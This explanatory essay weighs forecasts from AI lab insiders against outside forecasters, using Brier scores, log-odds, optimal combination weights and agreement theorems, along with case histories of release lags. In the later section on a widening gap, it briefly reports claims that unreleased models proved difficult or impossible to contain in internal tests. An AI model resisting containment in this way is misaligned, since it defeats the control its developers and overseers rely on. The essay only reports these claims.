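# How much weight to give AI lab insiders against outside forecasters

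## The question and the basic tools for combining forecasts

Forecast aggregation combines several people's predictions of one event into a single prediction. Economists have done it for more than fifty years, usually with some kind of average, and forecasters now use it to predict when an AI system will reach a given score on a test, when it will be able to do a certain kind of work, and how much money it will earn. Aggregation is more complicated for AI because the companies that build the most capable systems, usually called labs, have unreleased models that only a few forecasters have seen. Those forecasters often own shares in the company and have a duty to keep its secrets, which gives others some reason to doubt what they say.

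Suppose that 20 people forecast whether AI will gain a particular capability within a year. Nineteen are outsiders who work from published results, news and rumour, and each gives a probability of 10%. The twentieth is an insider who has used an unreleased model at a lab, and gives 70%. Someone who thinks the insider simply knows more will put the combined forecast near 70%, while someone who treats the insider's view as one more opinion, perhaps swayed by excitement, will keep it near 10%. The difference matters because a government that would start preparing at 70% might well do nothing at 10%.

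The example resembles the real situation. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that the two companies, which make Claude and ChatGPT, hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have put on sale. Outsiders do discount what insiders tell them. In November 2026 many forecasters moved towards earlier dates after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an assessment of research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found their surprise odd, since people with inside information had been "already shouting from the rooftops" that it pointed to short timelines. Mowshowitz also writes that one could argue from released models alone that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace,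 but that this argument fails once the internal models are included.

### Kinds of insider

An insider here is anyone with access to a lab's unreleased models or internal data. Insiders do not all see the same things. Executives have the widest view of the company, including its budgets and training plans. They also raise its money and speak for it in public. Researchers and engineers know the models from daily use, though sometimes only the part they work on. The two groups can disagree, and several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks are. Employees also disagree with each other about whether researchers can solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models. These disagreements are about risk, not dates, but they are a reason not to treat insiders' views as one opinion.

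Former employees may feel freer to talk, but their inside knowledge dates from their last day at work and quickly becomes outdated in a field that changes monthly. They may also still have a financial interest in the lab or a duty of secrecy.

Labs also give some outside assessors inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", and its conditions for evaluators include that they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Having no equity removes one reason to doubt assessors, but they may see less than employees do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's eleven weeks of work on Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed roughly 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted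 access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

Assessors also cannot share everything they do see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the team could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. The public therefore gets something like the lone 70% in the example, a conclusion without much of the evidence behind it, though it comes from someone with less to gain from it.

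### Kinds of question

The value of an insider's access depends heavily on the question. For example, forecasters might be asked to predict the best published score next quarter on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from an AI safety group, notes that insiders can use models, or get information about them, before the outside world hears of them. Someone at the lab may already have run an unreleased model on the benchmark, so on such a short-term question the insider sometimes already knows the result and is withholding it.

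Whether AI gains a capability within a year, as in the example, depends partly on models that exist and partly on work that nobody has done yet. The right forecast also depends on how the question is worded. If the question counts only systems that the public can use, the insider has to forecast whether a company will release the model as well as what the technology can do. Mills reports that people at both Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing their most advanced models. An insider who has watched an unreleased model perform the task might therefore sensibly give 70% rather than 99%. If the question counts anything that runs inside a lab, the same person ought to be close to certain, but outsiders would have trouble checking the answer.

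A forecast about transformative AI might instead have a five-year horizon, meaning five years between making the forecast and the date that settles it. "Transformative AI" is a loose term, but it usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The systems that would do this probably don't exist yet in any lab. Knowing about this year's unreleased model still helps insiders judge how fast AI is progressing, but most of what will happen in those five years is as unknown to them as to everyone else.

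Lab insiders have a clearer advantage in forecasting their companies' revenue than in forecasting AI's effects on the wider economy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people chosen for a strong scored record mostly on short-range geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress, while lab leaders had been a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. An executive who could see the sales figures had an obvious advantage on that question. But Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Those effects depend on how quickly hospitals, banks and ministries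 change the way they work, and labs have much less private data about that.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability is hard to call wrong. If the capability arrives, the 19 outsiders can fairly reply that things with a 10% chance do happen. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, and the usual first check is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 20% of the events they give a 20% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability.

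Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who sees neither toss should answer 25% every time. Someone who sees the first toss should answer 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they disagree in every round because one knows more. The 19 outsiders and the insider could likewise disagree because one side knows more, so a gap between 10% and 70% does not prove that anyone has reasoned badly.

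Comparing the two players requires a score that rewards knowledge as well as calibration. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the insider forecasts a 70% chance that the capability will arrive and it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Over many rounds of the coin game, the player who sees nothing averages 0.1875 and the player who sees the first toss averages 0.125.

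The Brier score is also "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, the same as answering 50% to everything. This penalty for exaggeration applies only when someone scores the forecasts, as tournaments do, and not when an executive gives a date in an interview.

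### Log-odds

Probabilities are awkward for combining evidence, so forecasters often convert them to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Taking the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so the pieces of evidence add on the log-odds scale. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it, and negative below it.

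Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it, and gets heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads as a fair one, so the odds that the coin is two-headed rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. A second heads doubles the odds again to 4:1, a probability of 4/5. Each heads adds 0.69 to the log-odds (using natural logarithms).

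Now suppose that two forecasters each report 2/3. If both watched the same flip, the right combined forecast is 2/3. If each watched a separate flip, it is 4/5, which is higher than either report. The reports are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the reports can't give the right answer in both. Choosing the right answer requires knowing, or assuming, whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

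The same arithmetic shows how much the insider in the example is asserting.

| Forecast | Odds | Log-odds | Brier score if the capability arrives | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Insider, 70% | 7 to 3 | +0.85 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Going from 10% to 70% means going from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 7 to 3, which multiplies the odds by 21. So if the insider would have said 10% without access, what they saw of the unreleased model must be 21 times as likely if the capability arrives within the year as if it doesn't. That is strong evidence, but not extraordinarily so. Watching a model almost complete the task might be enough, though a general impression that the new model is cleverer than the last one probably wouldn't be. The insider may also have been more optimistic than the panel before using the model, in which case the model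 contributed less than a factor of 21.

### The mean and the median

The two simplest ways to combine forecasts are the mean and the median. The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number, so everyone counts equally. The median is the middle forecast when they are put in order, or the average of the two middle ones if the number is even. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a study of economic forecasting, notes that the median is robust to extreme individual predictions. In the example, the mean is 13% and the median is 10%, and the median would still be 10% if the insider had said 99%.

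In a famous early example of combining forecasts, the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox in 1907. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014) gives the median guess as 1,207 pounds and the mean as 1,197. Galton had put the true weight at 1,198 pounds, but the corrected figure is 1,197, the same as the mean. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, concludes that equally weighted averages are hard to beat, even with methods that account for each forecaster's past accuracy. It finds little agreement on whether the mean or the median does better.

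Averages usually beat individuals because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Asking more people does not remove an error they all share. The 19 outsiders may have read the same few papers and so share errors. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post, suggests that most stated views on AI timelines may come from something like the same ten people. If that is even roughly true of the panel, 19 matching answers of 10% could provide only as much evidence as two or three independent answers.

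Averaging has another limitation, which matters when only one forecaster is an insider. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments with thousands of participants and found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by removing random error. Means and medians treat all disagreement as random error, so when people disagree because one of them knows something the others don't, averaging loses part of that knowledge.

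### Information, bias and noise

Whether the 70% deserves that treatment depends on the insider's information, bias and noise, which Satopää and colleagues distinguish in the paper with the two-toss game. Information is what the insider knows about the outcome, but only the part that the outsiders lack counts toward the insider's weight. Bias is a steady lean in one direction, such as a habit of expecting everything too soon. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, such as the effect of the insider's mood after one impressive demonstration. Any of the three could turn a 10% into a 70%. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, "arguably impossible", to tell bias from noise in forecasts of a single event. With forecasts of many events, one can estimate how much of each to expect.

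## What lab staff know before the public, and how long the advantage lasts

It is hard to measure how much lab staff know that outsiders don't. In the May 2026 Redwood Research essay on inside information, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a median guess that working at a leading AI company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

### The 2.5-month estimate

Shlegeris compares two ways for an outside researcher to learn more about AI. One is a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that employees normally get. The other is a crystal ball that shows everything the researcher would know at some future date without the job. A crystal ball that sees one day ahead is less useful than the job, and one that sees ten years ahead is far more useful. Shlegeris thinks the two are equally useful when the crystal ball sees about 2.5 months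 ahead.

Shlegeris reached this conclusion by considering three areas of knowledge, the most important of which is safety practice. Staff know how their company trains its models to behave well, what tends to go wrong and how colleagues fix it. Companies have published little, for example, about how they carry out character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Staff can also judge whether the people around them would make good decisions under pressure. Some employees told Shlegeris that inside information had moderately changed their views on the risk of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, while others said it had made little difference.

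Model capabilities come second. Algorithms come last, because Shlegeris doubts that the labs have many technical secrets. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones despite having less computing power and worse data, though their developers probably trained them partly on the output of closed models, which somewhat inflates their performance. Still, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI staff also learned early that just doing more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on long tasks would not produce massive gains. Knowing this would have made a forecaster less optimistic, so inside information is not always a reason to expect faster progress.

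The estimate is one person's guess, as Shlegeris acknowledges. The company staff Shlegeris asked gave a similar median answer, but nobody has done a proper survey. Shlegeris is also unusually well connected for an outsider, talks to lab researchers all the time and occasionally hears what sound like leaks. A forecaster who only reads the news would gain more from a lab job than Shlegeris would, so for most outsiders the job is probably equivalent to seeing more than 2.5 months ahead.

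A larger problem for forecasting is that the estimate measures how useful information is for making AI go well. Details of character training could matter a great deal for safety but do almost nothing to help predict when a model will reach a given benchmark score. Shlegeris thinks staff no longer learn about capabilities alone much sooner than outsiders do. The 2.5-month figure is therefore only a rough stand-in for the lead that matters when combining forecasts.

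### How long labs have kept results private

The gap between the end of training and release is a more direct measure of the lead on capabilities. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released it in March 2023. For about seven months, staff could use a model more intelligent than most outsiders would have expected. Outsiders knew it was coming but had no results to look at.

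The gap was longer for o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason step by step before answering. Redwood Research counts ten months of secrecy, from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*, to the release in September 2024. The secrecy was incomplete here too, since that same November Fortune (2023) relayed a Reuters report that Q* could ace basic mathematical tests and that some staff thought it might be a breakthrough. An outsider who took the rumour seriously would have been right, but it contained no scores, and a forecaster had little way to distinguish it from excitement about a project that would fail.

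More recent gaps are shorter. Redwood Research puts the gap for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about one month, though the exact dates make it six weeks. Staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published its system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks, on 7 April. Most outsiders waited longer to use such a model, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defending software against attack. A system card from Anthropic (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of a newer model, was out by 25 June, four months after staff first had the preview. The April date matters more for questions about benchmark scores, but outsiders may need to try a model themselves before they know much about how well it does useful work.

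Sometimes outsiders never get to test a model themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and found it noticeably better at many tasks, though the jump was smaller than the one to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic had no plans to release it. The disclosure came in a risk report that appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders thus learned roughly how good the model was about a month after that period ended, but they had no way to check Anthropic's account.

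These cases suggest that the lead on published results has fallen from most of a year to a month or two. Shlegeris attributes the change to competition, since a company that delays releasing a finished model risks losing customers to a rival. However, there are only four cases, and they exclude any model that a lab has kept entirely to itself.

### What one insider does not see

Staff at one lab can't directly see what other labs are doing. Someone at Anthropic has to wait for news of OpenAI's next model much as the public does, although Redwood Research notes that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their rivals. Forecasting questions often ask when any company will reach a milestone, and an insider whose lab is behind may know only that it won't be first. Insiders can also misjudge what their rivals know. Shlegeris had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already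 knew about the training method behind o1.

Staff also don't see everything in their own company. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive, which still leaves a lot the employee doesn't know. The share may be smaller for the most sensitive projects. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had tightened its controls on information. One person said of the work on o1 that "you either had everything or nothing". Two OpenAI employees giving forecasts in early 2024 might therefore have known very different amounts, and outsiders could not easily have told who knew more.

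Access also doesn't guarantee foresight. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes how the chatbot surprised the people who built it. Early testers had not taken to it, and OpenAI set it aside for a while before releasing it almost as a last resort. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, doubted that it would work, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, expected about a tenth of the excitement that followed. They knew the model's abilities well but misjudged the public's reaction, because they had learned little from months of private use about how many people would want it.

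One case that does concern capabilities is the V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It was much better than most people expected, including, according to Shlegeris, employees of American AI companies. Altman later disputed this. In NDTV's *Not Surprising At All*, he is quite relaxed about DeepSeek's rise and says he always expected serious competitors, but he admits he didn't foresee the timing. A forecaster gets little credit for expecting something to happen eventually, and the head of a rival company has an obvious reason to sound unsurprised.

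Insiders are finding it harder to measure their own models. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card that the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's most concrete tests, so it had to rely more on trends, which are noisy, and on reports from internal users, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". Late in the process, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. Axios reported that by the time of Model 2, the company's main task-based tests no longer registered improvements. An insider's private evidence may therefore be a colleague's impression after a week of use, and other forecasters should not treat that like a test score.

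### Why the gap may widen

Shlegeris expects the insiders' lead to shrink while competition forces companies to release models quickly, and then to grow, perhaps by a lot. If AI begins to speed up AI research, one company could move well ahead of the others and would then be under less pressure to sell its best model. METR's findings at Anthropic in autumn 2026 make this a real possibility. With faster research, two months of private information would also cover more progress than it does today.

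Many researchers expect labs to keep some models from the public. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government.

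The most common reason for secrecy, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Participants in ten interviews mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers can't also run experiments. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. Another expected labs to train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models that had learned from it. Participants in ten interviews gave the labs' need for money as a reason to release. A startup founder argued that companies which must raise another $20 billion every year have to show growing revenue, so they can't hold back their best product. The disagreement is mostly about which commercial pressure will be stronger. The sample is small, with only 25 of the 182 invited researchers taking part.

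Both pressures affected OpenAI's release of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had slowed the release because the model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. About two weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The delay was short for most of the model but longer for the abilities that outsiders might most want to assess.

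Computing power can widen the gap even when everyone has the same model. A model often does better on a hard problem if it can work for longer or make many attempts, and labs can let it do so. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that outsiders could predict internal capabilities better if companies disclosed how much of their internal computing goes to models that do privileged work such as AI research. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that one research run at Anthropic produced 31 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, in about 36 hours. It estimates that a $200-a-month subscription, used to its limit, would provide about 3 million in the same time.

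That tenfold difference explains why staff and ordinary subscribers can have such different impressions of AI. It is less of an obstacle for a serious forecaster. At the top public prices, 31 million tokens cost about $1,250, so a research group could afford to use as many with a released model. But it could not buy access to the unreleased model that Anthropic used for the run.

The strongest recent sign of a widening gap is Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026. According to its sources, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. They also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some staff wanted the companies to stop training new models. If the companies kept their best models permanently internal,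 the release lag would have no end, and outsiders would depend on what the companies chose to disclose.

The companies did not deny the problem exists. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

A forecaster should give the report's claims different weights. Public results support the claim that the unreleased models are very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and another helped OpenAI produce proofs for hundreds of problems. It is harder to judge how many employees think the models are unsafe, because the sources are anonymous, worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a small share of two large companies.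 The account contains no probabilities or dates, so it can't be combined directly with other forecasts. And if the breakthroughs shocked researchers, their forecasts shortly before would presumably have been too low.

### How quickly a lead loses its value

A simple model shows how much a lead of a few months is worth at different horizons. Suppose forecasters are predicting some measure of AI capability H months from now. Everyone knows the trend, but each month the measure also moves up or down by a random amount. These amounts are independent of one another and have the same typical size every month, so the measure's deviation from the trend is what statisticians call a random walk.

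An outsider who knows today's level faces H months of random movement. Because the movements are independent, their variances add, and so the typical size of the outsider's error grows with the square root of H. An insider with a lead of L months has already seen the first L movements and faces only the remaining H − L. The spread of the insider's errors, as a fraction of the outsider's, is therefore

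√((H − L)/H).

With a lead of L = 2.5 months and a three-month horizon, this is √(0.5/3), or 41%. The table also includes leads of 1.5 months, close to the lag for the Mythos Preview results, and 10 months, as with o1.

| Horizon | Lead of 1.5 months | Lead of 2.5 months | Lead of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 41% | 0% (already known) |
| 12 months | 94% | 89% | 41% |
| 2 years | 97% | 95% | 76% |
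| 5 years | 99% | 98% | 91% |

When forecasting three months ahead, the insider with a 2.5-month lead has less than half the outsider's typical error. The advantage is modest at one year and almost gone at five years.

The same model can be applied to the example of 19 outsiders at 10% and an insider at 70%. Suppose they are forecasting whether the measure will be above a certain line in 12 months. Private news from a 2.5-month lead would justify moving from 10% to 70% only if the measure had risen above its trend in that time by almost four times the typical amount. If movements follow a bell curve, the chance of such a rise is less than 1 in 10,000. With a ten-month lead, the required rise is only about 1.6 times the typical amount, and its chance is about 1 in 20. Real AI progress sometimes comes in jumps, so large surprises are more common than a bell curve implies. Still, an ordinary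 2.5-month lead probably doesn't explain such a large disagreement about a date a year away. The insider may know of an unusual breakthrough, have a longer lead, or be mistaken.

Lab staff could also know more about the trend itself, which the model assumes everyone knows equally well. Forecasters actually disagree about how fast AI is improving. Someone who underestimates the rate by one point per month will be 12 points too low after a year and 60 too low after five. This error grows in proportion to the forecast horizon, while the error from random movement grows only with the horizon's square root.

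Suppose that uncertainty about the rate and random movement contribute equally to the outsider's error at 12 months. An insider who knows the true rate and has the 2.5-month lead then has 63% of the outsider's typical error at one year and 40% at five years. The advantage is larger at the longer horizon, the reverse of the pattern in the table. Nobody in a lab knows the rate exactly, and it can change within five years, so the real advantage would be smaller. But a signal about the rate should stay useful for much longer than an early look at one model's scores.

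Shlegeris ranked algorithmic secrets last in importance for safety, but they may matter more for long-range forecasts. Early knowledge of the Chinchilla laws, or of the limits of reinforcement learning on long tasks, might have improved a five-year forecast more than a preview of GPT-4 would have, because it was knowledge about the rate of progress.

Outsiders can also see that progress has jumped but not why. Anthropic's published results for Mythos Preview showed that the model was well ahead of earlier ones. The company said the gains were above its previous trend, but attributed them to causes other than AI speeding up its research. That suggested a single jump more than a lasting change in pace, although Anthropic was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Four months later, according to Axios, the company was seeing signs that its models' ability to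 carry out research and development was accelerating.

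## When the better-informed forecaster should get all the weight

Information is nested when the insider knows everything the outsiders know and something more. If that insider also uses the evidence well and reports honestly, the best aggregate forecast is the insider's alone. If 19 outsiders say 10% and the insider says 70%, the aggregate should be 70%. It should still be 70% with 1,900 outsiders, because the insider has already taken all their evidence into account.

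### Why the outsiders' numbers add nothing

The best possible aggregate is the forecast someone would make after seeing everybody's evidence. When information is nested, the insider has already seen all of that evidence, so the best possible aggregate is the insider's own forecast.

The outsiders can be perfectly calibrated and still add nothing to the insider's forecast. They don't know what the insider has seen, but they can consider what it might be. Their 10% should equal the average of the forecasts the insider might give, weighted by their probabilities. Statisticians call this the law of iterated expectations.

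Suppose the insider and the outsiders all answer 1,000 questions like the one in the example. On 100 of them, the insider has seen something striking and gives 70%. On the other 900, the insider has seen that there is nothing striking and gives 3.3%. If the insider is calibrated, the event happens on about 70 of the 100 questions and about 30 of the 900. That makes about 100 events in 1,000 questions, so outsiders who answer 10% every time are calibrated too.

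| Forecast | On the 100 questions | On the 900 questions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each outsider | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Mean of all 20 people | 13% | 9.7% | 0.086 |
| Insider | 70% | 3.3% | 0.050 |

The mean captures only about a tenth of the improvement the insider's evidence makes possible. It is also badly calibrated, since events with a mean forecast of 13% happen 70% of the time.

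No other combination of the 20 forecasts does better than the insider's alone. Across all the questions on which the insider has seen the same evidence, the insider gives the same forecast, q, and a share q of the events happen. Any other forecast, c, raises the average Brier score on those questions by (c − q)², because the average squared distance to a set of outcomes is lowest at their mean. Using the mean of all 20 forecasts raises the score by an average of 0.036, from the insider's 0.050 to 0.086.

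Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove a more general version. A weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated itself if it gives some weight to two forecasts that differ. It uses all the information in the forecasts only if all the weight goes to someone who knows everything the others know. They think such a person is extremely unlikely to exist in practice. A lab insider will usually know nearly everything the outsiders know on some questions and much less of it on others, so it helps to know how quickly the right weight on the insider falls as the outsiders' own knowledge grows.

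### How the weight depends on shared errors

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, worked out the best weights for two forecasts of a quantity, such as the date on which AI will gain some capability. Here the two forecasts are the insider's and the outsiders' combined forecast. Assume that neither is too early or too late on average. Let sᵢ be the typical size of the insider's error, sₒ that of the outsiders' error, and r the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

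If the insider gets weight w and the outsiders get 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is

w²sᵢ² + (1 − w)²sₒ² + 2w(1 − w)r sᵢsₒ.

This is lowest when

w = (sₒ² − r sᵢsₒ) / (sᵢ² + sₒ² − 2r sᵢsₒ).

Suppose the insider's typical error is 6 months and the outsiders' is 12.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the insider | Typical error with that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
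|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5.4 months | 6.7 months |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 5.7 months | 7.2 months |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 6.0 months | 7.9 months |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 5.4 months | 8.6 months |

When the errors are unrelated, the outsiders deserve a fifth of the weight even though their errors are twice as large, because their mistakes sometimes cancel the insider's. This happens less as the correlation r rises. The insider should get all the weight when r reaches sᵢ/sₒ, which in this example is 6/12, or 0.5.

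Nested information produces exactly that correlation. The insider's errors come from things that nobody knows, so the outsiders make them too. The outsiders also make other errors, unrelated to the insider's, because they lack the insider's evidence. The shared errors have variance sᵢ², and dividing that by sᵢsₒ gives a correlation of sᵢ/sₒ. The insider with a few months' lead on a random walk is one example.

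A weight above 1 on the insider means a negative weight on the outsiders, so the combined forecast moves past the insider's, away from the outsiders'. At a correlation of 0.8, if the insider expects the capability in 12 months and the outsiders expect it in 24, the formula gives 8 months. A negative weight can make sense if everyone relies on the same misleading evidence and the outsiders rely on it more. For example, a popular benchmark might understate progress, making the insider's date somewhat too late and the outsiders' date much too late. The gap between the two dates then shows the direction of the shared error.

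In practice, few people should trust a weight of 1.33. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that the Bates-Granger weights perform poorly on real data. A likely reason is that forecasters have to estimate the error sizes and the correlation from past forecasts, and small mistakes in these estimates can change the weights a lot. In the table, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the outsiders' weight from zero to minus a third. A dozen scored forecasts are too few to measure the correlation that precisely, and most lab insiders have fewer.

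It therefore makes sense to cap the insider's weight at 1 and use the formula mainly to check rougher judgements. For example, a plain mean of 20 people gives the insider a weight of 5%. If the insider's errors are half as large as the panel's, the formula gives at least 80% for any correlation of zero or more. Doubts about the exact correlation can't justify a weight of 5%, which would require the insider to be much less accurate than the example assumes.

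### When the insider has seen the panel's forecast

Suppose the insider learns that the panel gives 10%, thinks about it, and still gives 70%. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two ideal reasoners could not keep disagreeing like this if they had the same priors and their current probabilities were common knowledge. Having the same priors means that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the two numbers, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. People who tell each other their probabilities and trust each other have common knowledge of them.

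To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the insider gives 70% and an outsider gives 10%. The insider would give 70% in every situation consistent with this common knowledge, so the event must have a probability of 70% across all those situations together. But the outsider would give 10% in every one of them, so the same probability must also be 10%, which is a contradiction.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* how two such people would reach agreement. The two take turns stating their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. If the number of possible situations is finite, they agree after finitely many rounds. They may repeat the same conflicting numbers for many rounds and then suddenly agree, because each repetition can rule out something the speaker might have seen.

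If the insider knows everything the outsiders know and more, the insider could have worked out the panel's 10% in advance and learns nothing from hearing it. The outsiders do learn from the insider's 70% and should move all the way to it. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call this kind of exchange a "didactic dialogue". The expert's view never changes, while the other person's can wander or even move further away before the two agree. In one of their examples, the expert keeps answering 75% and the other person answers 25% twice before accepting 75%.

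So an insider who hears the panel's forecast and doesn't change their own may be doing what a better-informed forecaster should, but an insider who ignores the panel would look the same. Asking for an explanation can help to tell them apart. An insider who can explain why the outsiders are at 10%, and which piece of private evidence would change the outsiders' minds, has probably considered their view. One who can only say that outsiders don't understand the technology may not have.

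If the insider does revise their forecast, say from 80% to 70%, the panel knew something the insider didn't. The 70% already accounts for it, so averaging 70% with the panel's 10% would count the panel's evidence twice.

Outsiders who don't move are harder to interpret. Often they gave their forecasts before they heard the insider's, in which case their 10% doesn't mean that 19 people rejected the insider's view. If they heard the insider's 70% and stayed at 10%, they may have evidence of their own or doubt the insider's honesty or judgement. Aumann suggests that even people who respect each other may suspect each other of systematic biases, and that some people disregard information they find unpleasant. Staying at 10% for a few rounds doesn't prove that anyone is irrational, because Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that any finite exchange of opinions could have come from two perfectly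 rational people, provided that neither claims to be certain and then meets with disagreement.

The outsiders may also not know how much evidence the insider's forecast is based on. Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias is unknown. Someone who thinks every bias equally likely and then sees one toss land heads should give a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. Someone who sees three heads and one tails should also give 2/3. Suppose an outsider has seen a separate toss land tails and so gives 1/3. If they pool their tosses with the other person's, they should both give 1/2 if the other person saw one toss, but 4/7 if the other person saw four. Similarly, one insider might say 70% after ten minutes with a model and another might say 70% after two months of tests. Outsiders with evidence of their own should move further towards the second insider's forecast, even though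 the two forecasts are the same.

Even full agreement doesn't guarantee that people have used all their evidence. A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and forecast whether the two numbers match. Both give 1/6. They learn nothing from hearing each other's forecasts, but they would know the answer if they compared dice. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare for ideal reasoners. Real people are much worse at inferring someone's evidence from their forecast, so insiders and outsiders should exchange reasons where secrecy rules allow it.

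### More evidence or better judgement

An insider can deserve deference for having more evidence or for reasoning better from shared evidence. The philosopher Ned Hall calls the first kind of person a "database expert" and the second an "analyst expert". Lab staff are mainly database experts on AI capabilities. Superforecasters are closer to analyst experts, since they were selected for their scored forecasting record rather than their access to information.

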